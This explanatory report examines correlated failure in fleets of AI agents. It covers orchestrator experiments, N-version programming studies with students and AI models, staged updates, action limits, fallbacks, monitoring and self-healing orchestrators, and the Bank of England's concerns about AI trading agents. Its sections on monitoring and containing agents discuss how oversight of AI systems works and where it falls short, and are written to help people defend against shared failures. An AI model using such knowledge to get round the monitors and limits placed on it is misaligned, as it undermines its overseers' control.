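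Financial research was easy to divide because one worker could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third the effect on its business, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not divide well. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was necessary. Messages between the agents also used up part of the fixed total budget, which left less for the work itself. A team with a larger budget might have lost less.

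The comparison is somewhat unfair to independent agents because the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results may reflect the lack of any check on their answers more than the lack of a coordinator. In a fourth arrangement, agents discussed the task as equals. They did slightly better than orchestrated teams on office work, web research and Minecraft, and slightly worse on financial research and fixing software.

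Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work errors created, not how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed on about 62% of tasks, only 1.14 times the single agent's rate of about 55%. After accounting for other differences between the systems, the researchers found no significant overall link between their measure of amplification and success.

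Orchestrators seemed to catch some kinds of mistake. The rate at which agents overlooked information they already had was 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% under an orchestrator. The rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. But the orchestrator also introduced a new kind of failure, such as misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%. This rose to 12.4% when workers could also message each other directly.

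Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. The researchers consider this their most reliable result. It suggests that as models improve, orchestration will stop raising success rates on many of today's tasks, though it may still help with harder ones or save time. The software and command-line results are less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

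The experiments are also small compared with the systems that companies now advertise. Kim and colleagues tried at most nine agents. On a fixed budget, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under an orchestrator. An orchestrator with 300 workers and a much larger budget could behave quite differently.

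## Which safeguards limit correlated failure?

No single safeguard covers every kind of correlated failure. A second AI model may help if the first has an unusual blind spot, but not if both models use the same wrong map. Limiting what agents can do protects against many more faults but also blocks useful work.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Where it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different programs or models | A mistake peculiar to one of them | Shared mistakes and wrong shared information | Several systems to build and run |
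| Staged updates | Faults that appear soon after a change | Faults that need rare conditions | Slower repairs and mixed versions |
| Varied or random instructions | Crowding | An instruction that is wrong for everyone | Some agents get a worse option |
| Limits on actions or requests | Runaway activity and overload | Harm that stays below the limit | Delays when demand is genuine |
| A fallback without the coordinator | A coordinator that goes silent | Agents whose fallbacks get in each other's way | More capable agents and regular tests |
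| Staff for the worst hour | Surges in requests for help | Events that cut communications | Staff with little to do on most days |

Researchers have tested the first of these safeguards in controlled experiments since the 1970s. The arguments for the others rely mostly on past failures and simple arithmetic.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

Engineers who need a very reliable program can ask several teams to write it independently, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. They call this N-version programming. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 tests, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail on the same test only about three times in a million.

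*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

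Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

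Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who promoted N-version programming, and some of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, 82 faults were removed before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They added that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, tested for independence and also found that failures were not independent.

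Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, but their claim was narrow. Voting helped a great deal in their own data, and they did not say it was useless.

### The same experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the next million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

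The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Programs written by different models and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs still reduced failures, as the table shows. It gives average failures per million tests.

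| Programs | One program | Vote among three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (1986) | 700 | 40 | About 18 times |
| 20 in the NASA study | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| 48 by AI models (2026) | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left only about one failure per million for the students' programs and fewer than one per million for the AI programs.

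Even the threefold reduction depends heavily on a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the AI programs' failures. Without it, the programs would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 with voting. Groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, which suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one.

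More testing might have been a cheaper remedy. A program that fails 419 times in a million, the highest rate for any group of three, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000. The testers would have to know the right answers, because comparing the programs with each other would not reveal a mistake they all shared.

Testing has limits when failures must be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson mention a standard that allows critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion hours, or over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for failure rates this low, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

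### Several models or several coordinators?

Asking several AI models to check an order has the same weakness as voting among programs, because some questions are hard for every model. AI has made extra programs cheap to write, but running three models costs more than running one, and the added models may be less accurate. Suppose the best model is right 95% of the time and the two added models are each right 80% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right only 94.4% of the time.

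The models should also answer before they see each other's answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that AI agents can reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus.

A company could divide its fleet between two coordinators, so that a fault in one affects only half of the agents. Suppose each coordinator fails one day in 100. With a single coordinator, the whole fleet stops on one day in 100. With two coordinators that share a tenth of their failures, the whole fleet stops on just over one day in 1,000, but half of it stops on nearly two days in 100. The average number of stopped agents is the same in both cases, so the split is worthwhile if losing the whole fleet at once is more than twice as bad as losing half. This is likely for ambulances and less likely for vacuum cleaners.

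Two coordinators also have to avoid sending their vehicles to the same place. If they need a shared map or schedule to do so, an error in it can cause both to fail at once.

### Updating a few agents first

A company can install an update on a few agents and wait before updating the rest. This would probably have prevented the 2024 dispatch outage in Washington, DC. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend testing AI agents first in simulation, then gradually moving to settings where they could do more harm.

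A larger or longer trial is more likely to reveal a fault. Suppose an update makes each car break down one day in 100. If a company tries it on ten cars for a week, the company has only about an even chance of seeing a single breakdown. With 100 cars, the chance is over 99.9%.

A trial can easily miss a fault that builds up slowly. The memory fault that froze London's ambulance system grew with every dispatch and took three weeks to show. In a trial with a tenth as many dispatches, it would have taken about 30 weeks. A trial on ordinary days also would not show how robotaxis behave in a power cut.

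Staged updates leave agents running different versions for a while, which can be dangerous, as it was at Knight Capital, where one server was outdated. Before starting a staged update, a company needs to check that the versions can work together and have a quick way to undo the update.

### Spreading agents out

When agents crowd together, the coordinator can give them different instructions or assign them at random. If a routing app randomly assigned 100 drivers to two roads, each road would usually get between 40 and 60 drivers. That is a little worse than an even split, but the app doesn't need to predict how drivers will react to its advice.

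Random delays also keep agents from acting all at once. Suppose 1,000 agents lose contact with a server and all try to reconnect when it returns. If each first waits for a random time of up to a minute, about 17 will arrive each second instead of 1,000 at once. This adds an average delay of 30 seconds, which matters much more when an agent is dispatching an ambulance than when it is writing a report.

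Randomly varying the instructions does not help if every option is wrong. If a system splits drivers between two roads that both lead to a closed bridge, none of them can cross.

### Limits on what agents can do

A limit on agents' actions can contain a failure before anyone understands it. Suppose a shop's AI agents normally issue 200 refunds an hour, and the shop stops them at 1,000 until a person approves more. A faulty instruction to refund every customer would cause at most 1,000 refunds before someone had to look. A similar limit on orders would have prevented most of Knight Capital's losses.

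The shop's limit on refunds would also make customers wait after a genuine product recall, when thousands deserve their money back. Staff could raise the limit quickly, but if they get used to approving every request, it no longer protects the shop. Trading halts are also limits, and the market crashes showed that they can help buyers return or make sellers rush to sell.

A company can also limit how many agents might need help at the same time. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis, the 20 remote assistants could have kept up with the surge if only about 220 cars had been on the road. A company that parked the rest as soon as requests rose would lose nearly three quarters of its service, but the remaining cars would keep moving. The company would have to act early, because stuck cars can't drive to a car park.

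### Staffing for the worst hour

The alternative is to employ the 73 assistants the surge would require. Keeping the extra 53 on duty at all times would take about 464,000 hours of work a year, although seven assistants would be enough on an ordinary day.

Training other employees to help in an emergency costs much less, and Southwest Airlines did this after its scheduling crisis. Several companies might also share a reserve of assistants. Sharing works well for faults inside one company but poorly for a power cut, when every robotaxi company in the city may need the same people. Sizing the reserve for average demand would repeat the mistake of assuming that requests for help are independent.

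### A fallback can be the failure

Agents should have something safe to do when the coordinator is silent or clearly wrong. Knight and Leveson described two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Around Gothenburg, Sweden, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

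Red signals work as a fallback because railways are designed for trains to stop at them. Even on railways, though, this fallback makes stoppages more common. If each program is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and rarely at the same time, they disagree about twice in 1,000. The railway accepts about twice as many interruptions in exchange for far fewer undetected errors.

The dispute over the 1986 experiment touched on this trade-off. One critic argued that a group of three programs had failed only if a majority gave the same wrong answer, since otherwise the disagreement would be visible. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that stopped every time would count as perfectly reliable. Whether a visible disagreement counts as a failure depends on whether the system can stop safely.

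Agents that can each stop safely alone may not be able to stop safely at the same time, as with the robotaxis in Wuhan and the market makers' programs that paused in 2010. Similarly, UK Finance, a trade association for banks, says that a provider shared by many firms could disrupt all of them at once if it shuts down as a precaution.

AI agents could run into the same problem. Suppose an orchestrator stops responding and each of its 300 workers is programmed to take over the task. The company then has 300 orchestrators, each of which may start more workers. If every worker instead finishes its current part, saves the result and waits, the failure does little harm unless the task is urgent.

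A good fallback lets each agent respond to its surroundings, so that a car, for example, leaves a busy lane before it stops. The owner also has to test the fallback with many agents at once and retest it whenever working methods change, as the failure of London's backup server showed.

### Can detection and repair remove the shared risk?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't limit correlated failure. In their models, monitoring reduces only the independent part of the risk, just as adding more agents does. The shared part falls only if the system depends less on the shared model or if the harmful action is made impossible in advance. For example, a bank whose agents cannot move more than $10,000 could not lose $1 million in one transfer, however badly the model misread its instructions.

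The result for irreversible harm follows partly from assuming that monitoring cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is realistic for a trade that takes a millisecond, but a bank can hold a large payment for an hour while someone checks it. Nagaraj and Lee might count the delay as prevention, in which case the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they say that fitting the models to real data is the central open problem. The AI programs in Ron's experiment do fit the general pattern, since voting could not eliminate the failures they shared.

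Nagaraj and Lee also find that companies have too little incentive to invest in prevention. A company pays for its own safeguards but bears only some of the harm when its failure spreads to others.

Detection is more useful for harm that can be undone. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, designed an orchestrator that looks for signs of a fault, infers its type and chooses a matching repair. If a tool does not respond, the orchestrator waits and tries again. If its information is out of date, it fetches a new copy, and if two sources disagree, it checks them against each other. It then verifies the result, and a fixed budget limits its attempts.

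They tested it on 100 tasks with deliberately introduced faults. With only one repair attempt allowed, choosing the right repair made the most difference.

| Method | Tasks completed in the main test | With one repair attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, repair and verify | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Try the same step again | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Make a new plan | 93.8% | 88.2% |

In a separate test with faults that led to plausible but wrong answers, the new orchestrator let none of them through.

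These results probably overstate how well the design works, because its repairs work only for types of fault that the designers had listed in advance. In the earlier experiment with chains of sums, Claude rarely recovered without a correct value to compare with. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also tested only one orchestrator at a time. If a thousand orchestrators used the same check, they would all approve the wrong answers it failed to catch. The limit on retries may help most against correlated failure, because it reduces traffic to a service that is already struggling.

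### What financial authorities have said

Financial regulators have worried about similar AI models for some time. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock.

In June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents that reacted in unison might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she also said having a person check everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic. In her view, regulators have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the agents' behaviour.

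The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. It adds that firms are becoming more interconnected because they rely on the same technologies and providers.

So far most agents in finance have limited freedom. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Conditional autonomy was reported by 22% and broad autonomy by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank considers agent use limited in the most important financial functions. But firms that use AI only for advice could still make the same mistake if they all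 followed the same advice.

Firms already have to maintain effective controls over their operations. Newer measures aimed at AI agents are mostly recommendations or research. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates regulators but can't make binding rules, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as testing and management oversight. The Bank of England is helping to run Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. In October 2026, it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

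None of these steps requires firms to use different models or limits how many can rely on the same one. The closest binding power in Britain lets the Treasury designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party", which brings it under financial regulators' supervision. According to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in April 2026 that the power was "sitting unused", and a minister said the government expected to make its first decisions that year.

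Supervising the supplier of a shared model could make the model less likely to fail, but it would not make firms' decisions more varied. Regulators may have good reason not to require variety. A rule that forced some banks to use a less accurate model would cause more ordinary mistakes, and the crisis it was meant to prevent might never happen.

### When safeguards make things worse

Heavy safeguards are a burden every day, while the failure they prevent may come once a decade. False alarms can be a large part of that burden. If a monitor that can stop a whole fleet raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, it will stop the fleet unnecessarily about once every three years. If a real fault shared across the fleet occurs once every ten years, nearly four in five stops will be false alarms, and staff may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

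Safeguards also add parts that can fail, and Knight and Leveson note that backup components can make a system less reliable for this reason. Waymo's checks at dark junctions and the separate trading halts of August 2015 were both precautions that worsened disruptions that had already begun.

Cheap safeguards that work without knowing the cause of a failure have the strongest case. Examples are limiting orders, adding a short random delay, and releasing updates to a few machines first. Using several models or coordinators is harder to justify for routine work, because it costs more and they may still make the same mistakes. It makes more sense where a failure of the whole fleet would be much worse than many small ones, provided the owner has measured how often the models fail together.
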